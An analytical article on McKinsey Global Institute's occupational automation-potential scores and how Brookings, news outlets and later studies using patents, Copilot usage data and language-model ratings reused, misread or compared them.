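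Other outlets reported the local percentages as job losses. BNN Bloomberg's *Small energy or manufacturing-reliant towns most in danger of job automation* (2017) described the towns as "most prone to losing jobs to robots". Global News reported that nearly half of local work in Wood Buffalo, Alberta, "could be lost", though it did not use the 7.7 million figure. Canadian Manufacturing's *46 per cent of Canadian work activities at risk from automation* correctly referred to work activities in its headline, but the line below referred to jobs being lost.

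### Brookings' maps of the United States

Muro and colleagues had better data than the Canadian researchers. MGI gave them its occupation scores, so they didn't have to match occupations between countries, and EMSI, a commercial data firm, supplied employment by occupation for every state, metropolitan area and county. They found an average automation potential of 46 percent nationally, the same as in MGI's own report, and sorted jobs into three bands.

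| Exposure | Share of tasks that technology could do | US jobs, 2016 | Share of employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% or more | 36 million | 25% |
| Medium | 30% to 70% | 52 million | 36% |
| Low | below 30% | 57 million | 39% |

Only half a percent of workers, about 740,000 people, were in occupations that technology could take over completely.

Automation potential varied little among states, from 48.7 percent in Indiana to 42.4 percent in New York, but more among smaller areas. Rural areas averaged about 50 percent, and small industrial cities such as Kokomo, Indiana, reached about 55 percent. Among the 100 largest metropolitan areas, Toledo, Ohio, was near the top at 50 percent, and San Jose, California, was near the bottom at 40 percent. Places with more university graduates generally had lower scores.

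Muro and colleagues found a clearer link between automation potential and pay than MGI had described. Average automation potential was highest in the lowest-paid occupations and fell steadily as wages rose, but individual occupations varied widely. For example, food preparation workers and home health aides earned about $23,000 and $24,000 a year, while their automation potential was 91 and 11 percent, respectively. Muro and colleagues also cautioned that artificial intelligence might begin to affect better-paid work, a possibility Brookings examined in a second study that November.

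Average automation potential differs between demographic groups because they do different jobs. Men averaged 43 percent and women 40, because men hold most jobs in production and transport. Workers aged 16 to 24 averaged 49 percent, against 40 for those aged 25 to 54, largely because so many young people work in food service. Hispanic workers averaged 47 percent, American Indian workers 45, Black workers 44, white workers 40 and Asian workers 39.

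These figures are not on the same scale as the regional ones. If men average 43 percent and women 40, the whole workforce cannot average 46. Muro and colleagues took the demographic data from a census survey rather than EMSI, which probably explains the discrepancy. Comparing women's 40 percent with San Jose's 40 percent would therefore be a mistake, but comparing groups with each other, or places with each other, is still reasonable.

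The study's use of dates is harder to defend. Muro and colleagues defined each score as the share of tasks that could be automated "by 2030 or in next decades" with currently demonstrated technology, and wrote that 52 million jobs would have medium exposure by 2030, but MGI's scores had no date. Elsewhere they called their estimates an upper bound, "perhaps even an extreme one", said the estimates described "what is possible—not what is likely", and cited MGI's projection that full adoption would come no earlier than 2065.

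The two descriptions are inconsistent, because the scores are an upper bound only for the technology that MGI assessed. By 2030 the technology will have improved, and machines may be able to do a larger share of today's tasks than the supposed maximum.

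## Academic reuse and how the estimates have aged

Meindl, Frank and Mendonça (2021) also attached the year 2030 to MGI's scores, as Brookings did. Their academic paper, *Exposure of occupations to technologies of the fourth industrial revolution*, used the occupation scores as data. They cite the Tableau Public workbook itself, which they opened on 10 April 2021, more than five years after MGI's first chart went online.

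Other research draws on MGI more loosely. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) lists the 2017 report among earlier studies but uses none of its numbers. *Robots at Work* (Patel, 2018), a paper in the research repository of Canada's Memorial University, uses MGI's rates for the 18 capabilities, but not its occupation scores, to judge which skills machines might take over. Patel calls the result an "automation probability", although MGI did not estimate probabilities. The paper's main findings, the 42 and 18 percent of Canadian workers above a 70 percent threshold, come from Lamb (2016).

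### Comparing the scores with patents

Meindl and colleagues wanted to measure how much new technology bears on each occupation without relying on experts' opinions, so they counted patents. They compared the abstracts of 15.3 million patents filed between 1970 and 2020 with more than 20,000 task descriptions in O*NET. Their software represented words as lists of numbers that are close when the meanings are close, so a patent could match a task even if the two had no words in common. They linked a patent to a task when the similarity passed a set threshold.

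They then divided the patents into two groups, using categories from the European Patent Office. "Fourth industrial revolution" patents cover connected and data-driven technology, such as AI, machine vision and autonomous robots. The rest cover older technology. To measure an occupation's exposure to each group, they took the logarithm of the number of patents linked to each of its tasks, then averaged the results, giving more weight to important tasks. The logarithm keeps a few tasks with hundreds of thousands of patents from dominating the average.

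Meindl and colleagues compared these exposures with MGI's automation potential for 545 occupations. The correlation with exposure to older patents was 0.64, which means that this exposure accounts for about 41 percent (0.64 squared) of the variation in MGI's scores. The relationship with newer patents was curved, with the lowest automation potential in occupations with medium exposure. The published graph groups the occupations into 25 bins. If the 0.64 was calculated from the bin averages, it overstates the link for individual occupations.

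The correlation is modest evidence that MGI's experts ranked occupations sensibly. Their scores are high where inventors have long been patenting machines, mostly in manual work such as production and construction. But the two measures are not fully independent, because both start from O*NET's descriptions. The correlation also cannot show that employers automated anything. A patent records an invention that its owner may never sell, although Meindl and colleagues describe patents as an indicator of how far technology has spread.

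Meindl and colleagues are wrong to say that MGI's scores describe automation that might actually be implemented by 2030, whereas other measures describe general potential. MGI's definition covers technology that had already been demonstrated, and it includes no date. In their comparison table, they describe MGI's measure as "potential future capabilities of technology", the same words they use for Frey and Osborne's. This correctly presents the score as a measure of potential, but "future" is still a mistake.

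The correlation doesn't depend on the date, but one of their conclusions does. They suggest that older technologies might drive near-term automation, which would follow only if MGI's scores forecast the near term. A simpler explanation is that MGI asked, in about 2015, what technology could already do, and most of that technology was of the older kind.

### A measure of AI exposure that reverses the ranking

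In January 2019, Brookings used MGI's scores to show that automation potential was highest in low-paid work. That November, the same researchers found in *What Jobs Are Affected by AI?* that better-paid and better-educated workers were the most exposed to AI (Muro, Whiton and Maxim, 2019). They replaced MGI's expert scores with a measure by Michael Webb, then a doctoral student at Stanford. They argued that experts knew robots and ordinary software well, but that AI was too new for anyone to have much experience of its uses at work.

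*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (Webb, 2019) also used patents. Webb collected about 16,400 that mentioned terms such as "neural network" and extracted verb-object pairs from their titles, for example "diagnose disease". He then looked for similar pairs in O*NET's task descriptions. An occupation scores high if pairs that are common in AI patents often appear in its important tasks. The average score is zero, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation above the average.

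Market research analysts scored 3.03 and sales managers 2.77, while restaurant cooks scored −1.37. Exposure peaked at around the 90th percentile of pay. The table shows some of the November scores beside MGI's 2016 figures.

| Occupation or industry | MGI automation potential | Webb's AI exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Welders, cutters, solderers and brazers | 90% | −0.35 |
| Registered nurses | below 30% | 0.44 |
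| Dental hygienists | 13% | 0.60 |
| Accommodation and food service | 73% | −0.84 |
| Manufacturing | 59% | 0.61 |
| Education | 27% | −0.17 |

Welders and dental hygienists swap positions between the rankings for automation potential and AI exposure, but manufacturing is high on both measures and education is low on both, so one ranking is not simply the reverse of the other. Metropolitan areas also rank differently on the two measures. San Jose was near the bottom of the 100 largest for automation potential but first for AI exposure.

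The two measures differ partly because they cover different technologies. Webb built separate scores for robots, software and AI, and found that low-wage jobs were most exposed to robots, middle-wage jobs to software and high-wage jobs to AI. MGI combined all three in one percentage, at a time when machines could do far more routine physical and clerical work than expert work.

MGI and Webb also defined exposure differently. MGI counted an activity only if technology could do it to a human standard. Webb counted an activity if AI patents described something similar, whether the AI would replace workers, help them or do only a small part of their job. For example, Muro and colleagues cited research showing that image recognition affects just two of the 29 tasks that O*NET lists for radiologists. They stressed that exposure means some effect is likely, good or bad.

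Meindl and colleagues found no correlation between their own scores and Webb's scores for AI, although both were built from patents. They suggested that the results differed partly because of how the studies matched patents to tasks and which technologies they chose.

The November study used MGI's data only to set the cutoffs between low, medium and high exposure. Muro and colleagues found the percentiles at which MGI's scores reached 30 and 70 percent, then applied those percentiles to Webb's scores. They reported that 18 percent of US jobs had high exposure to AI, compared with 25 percent for automation in January. The method puts roughly the same share of occupations in the top group both times. The lower figure therefore shows only that the occupations most exposed to AI employ fewer people than those most exposed to automation, not that AI can do less than other automation.

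The reversal puzzled readers enough that Brookings published an explanation, *Automation and AI sound similar, but may have vastly different impacts*. It pointed out that managing people, applying expertise and dealing with others, which had seemed safe from automation, were prominent in the jobs most exposed to AI. It also misreported the January results, stating that 47 percent of Hispanic workers were in jobs that could be partly or wholly automated, when 47 percent was the average automation potential of their jobs.

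### The 2016 scores and present-day AI

The 2016 ratings have aged worst for work with language and code. McKinsey Quarterly gave coding software as an example of applying expertise, a category with an average automation potential of 18 percent. MGI did not publish a score for coding itself, and it placed web developers near the middle of its ranking of occupations. Still, few people would now give coding as an example of work that is hard to automate.

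Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft found that programming was already among the activities for which the company's Copilot chatbot was most useful in 2024. Compared with their results, a well-known earlier set of predictions underestimated AI's relevance to software developers and proofreaders. They add that models have improved dramatically since 2024, especially as agents, which can carry out a long series of steps.

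MGI had anticipated part of this change. In 2016 it estimated that if machines could understand everyday language as well as the median person, automation potential would rise from 43 to 66 percent in finance and insurance, and from 53 to 60 percent in retail.

Such jumps were possible because one missing capability was enough to rule out automating an activity. In finance, language understanding was the only missing capability for activities taking up 23 percent of working time. In retail the figure was 7 percent, probably because more of the remaining work also needed physical or social skills.

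Language models now meet MGI's condition, at least for everyday communication. But the 66 percent figure is not a current estimate for finance, because MGI's scenario changed only one of the 18 capabilities, and AI has also improved at reasoning, writing and recognising images. The scenario is more useful as evidence that MGI correctly identified a major bottleneck.

McKinsey's November 2025 report estimated that 57 percent of US work hours could technically be automated. This is MGI's closest current equivalent to its 2017 national figure of 46 percent. Both measure technical potential, but the 11-point increase is only a rough guide to technical progress because the 2025 research also looked at whole workflows and the mix of US jobs had changed. Without the underlying scores, outsiders cannot separate the effects of better technology from those of changes in method.

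The report attributed 44 of the 57 points to "agents" and 13 to "robots". It used "agents" for all machines that do non-physical work and "robots" for all machines that do physical work, whether or not they use AI. In 2016, predictable physical work alone had contributed about 14 or 15 points to the national total. If MGI drew the line between physical and non-physical work in the same place both times, the whole increase came from non-physical work.

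MGI's September 2026 report, the source of the 11 million workers in the headlines, estimates something different. Ramírez and colleagues' base estimate is that by 2035 automation will reduce labour demand by the equivalent of about 36 million jobs, while growth will add more than 40 million. The 11 million workers are about 7 percent of current employees.

In the Fortune article *McKinsey: Automation could absorb half of U.S. work hours by 2035*, Estrada (2026) gave two more figures from that report. AI could automate more than half of US work hours over the next decade, and about 80 percent of office and administrative support hours by 2035. The first figure is easy to confuse with the 57 percent estimate from 2025, which had no target date.

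In the 2026 figures, automation could take over more than half of all hours, but the 36 million job equivalents are a little under a quarter of employment, if 11 million workers are 7 percent of employees. Ramírez and colleagues explain that automating work does not reduce the demand for labour by an equal amount.

| MGI figure | What it measures | Comparable with the original 45 or 46%? |
|---|---|---|
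| 66% of finance, 2016 | potential if machines understood everyday language | no, a hypothetical for one industry |
| 57% of US hours, 2025 | potential of technology demonstrated by 2025 | roughly, allowing for changes in method |
| More than half of US hours, 2026 | automation over the next decade | no, it has a date |
| 36 million jobs, 2026 | modelled fall in labour demand by 2035 | no, it counts job equivalents |
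| 11 million workers, 2026 | modelled moves between occupations by 2035 | no, it counts people |

### Scores from chatbot use and from a language model

MGI's researchers judged what technology could do. Tomlinson and colleagues looked at what people used it for. They analysed 200,000 anonymised US conversations with Copilot from January to September 2024. A language model matched each conversation to O*NET's list of 332 broad work activities, separating what the user wanted to achieve from what the AI did. They then calculated a score for each occupation:

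AI applicability = sum over its activities of (1 if people use Copilot for the activity often enough, 0 if not) × (share of tasks completed) × (share of conversations in which the AI could handle at least a moderate part of the activity) × (importance of the activity to the occupation)

An activity with a weight of 0.2 in an occupation adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08 to the score if Copilot completes 80 percent of the tasks and can handle a moderate part of the activity in half of the conversations. MGI would have counted it as 0.2 or nothing. The Microsoft scores depend heavily on how much use counts as "often enough", so they are better for ranking occupations than for estimating a share of work.

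Translators, writers and sales representatives scored among the highest, and mainly physical occupations scored among the lowest. Scores correlated only weakly with pay (0.13). MGI's scores had been highest for low-paid work and Webb's for well-paid work, so the relationship between "exposure" and pay depends on the measure. The two AI measures also differ on sales and office support jobs, which score below average on Webb's measure but near the top on Microsoft's.

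Usage data also have gaps. These data cover only Copilot, one of many chatbots, and provide no information about robots. People may also use Copilot for an activity outside work. However, Tomlinson and colleagues published their scores and the components behind them, and report that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics now uses the scores in its own categories of AI exposure.

*Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) stayed closer to MGI's approach but replaced the experts with a language model. The model rated 18,797 O*NET tasks in each of 124 countries, producing more than 2.3 million ratings. A task counts as exposed if available technology could take over a meaningful share of it at acceptable quality and cost under that country's conditions. The model also classified whether the technology would mainly replace or assist workers, and whether AI was central to it.

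Rating each country separately changes the results substantially. MGI's national figures reflected each country's mix of jobs and put India above the United States. In the Atlas, exposure generally rises with income, from 3.3 percent of tasks in South Sudan to 61.6 percent in China. In low-income countries, an average of 43 percent of tasks would count as exposed under US conditions but not under local ones. These percentages are not comparable with MGI's because the Atlas measures tasks instead of hours and takes cost into account.

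Ratings from a language model still involve judgement. Garg and colleagues had a second model rate a large set of tasks, and for roughly a quarter of them it gave a different answer about whether the task was exposed. But anyone can download the Atlas's ratings, unlike MGI's, and read the reason given for each one.

Garg and colleagues also checked their scores against the technology that firms use. In 11 of 12 countries, country-specific scores were better than fixed industry scores at predicting how advanced firms' technology was. Adding the country-specific scores to a model of firms' AI use improved its predictions in 19 of 23 countries. These are tests of adoption, and the Atlas does not measure what happened to jobs or wages.

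### Tests against later employment

None of these studies tested MGI's occupation scores against later changes in employment or job tasks. Meindl and colleagues came closest. Across 704 occupations, they found slower job growth between 2012 and 2018 where exposure to newer patents was higher. They measured exposure with their own patent scores, and MGI's scores influenced only the shape of the curve they fitted. They cautioned that the result needed confirmation with more detailed data.

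Researchers have tested other measures of exposure. Webb applied his method to earlier technologies, software and industrial robots, and found that employment and wages fell in the occupations most exposed to them. Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025) combined a different text-based measure with US census data and found that technology in the 20th century had raised demand for occupations with better-paid and better-educated workers. These results suggest that exposure scores can be informative about later employment, but they do not validate MGI's scores.

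Employment is an imperfect test of MGI's scores, as the growth in supermarket cashiers shows. A better test would be whether workers later spent less time on the activities MGI classed as automatable, but outside researchers cannot run it without MGI's unpublished activity ratings.
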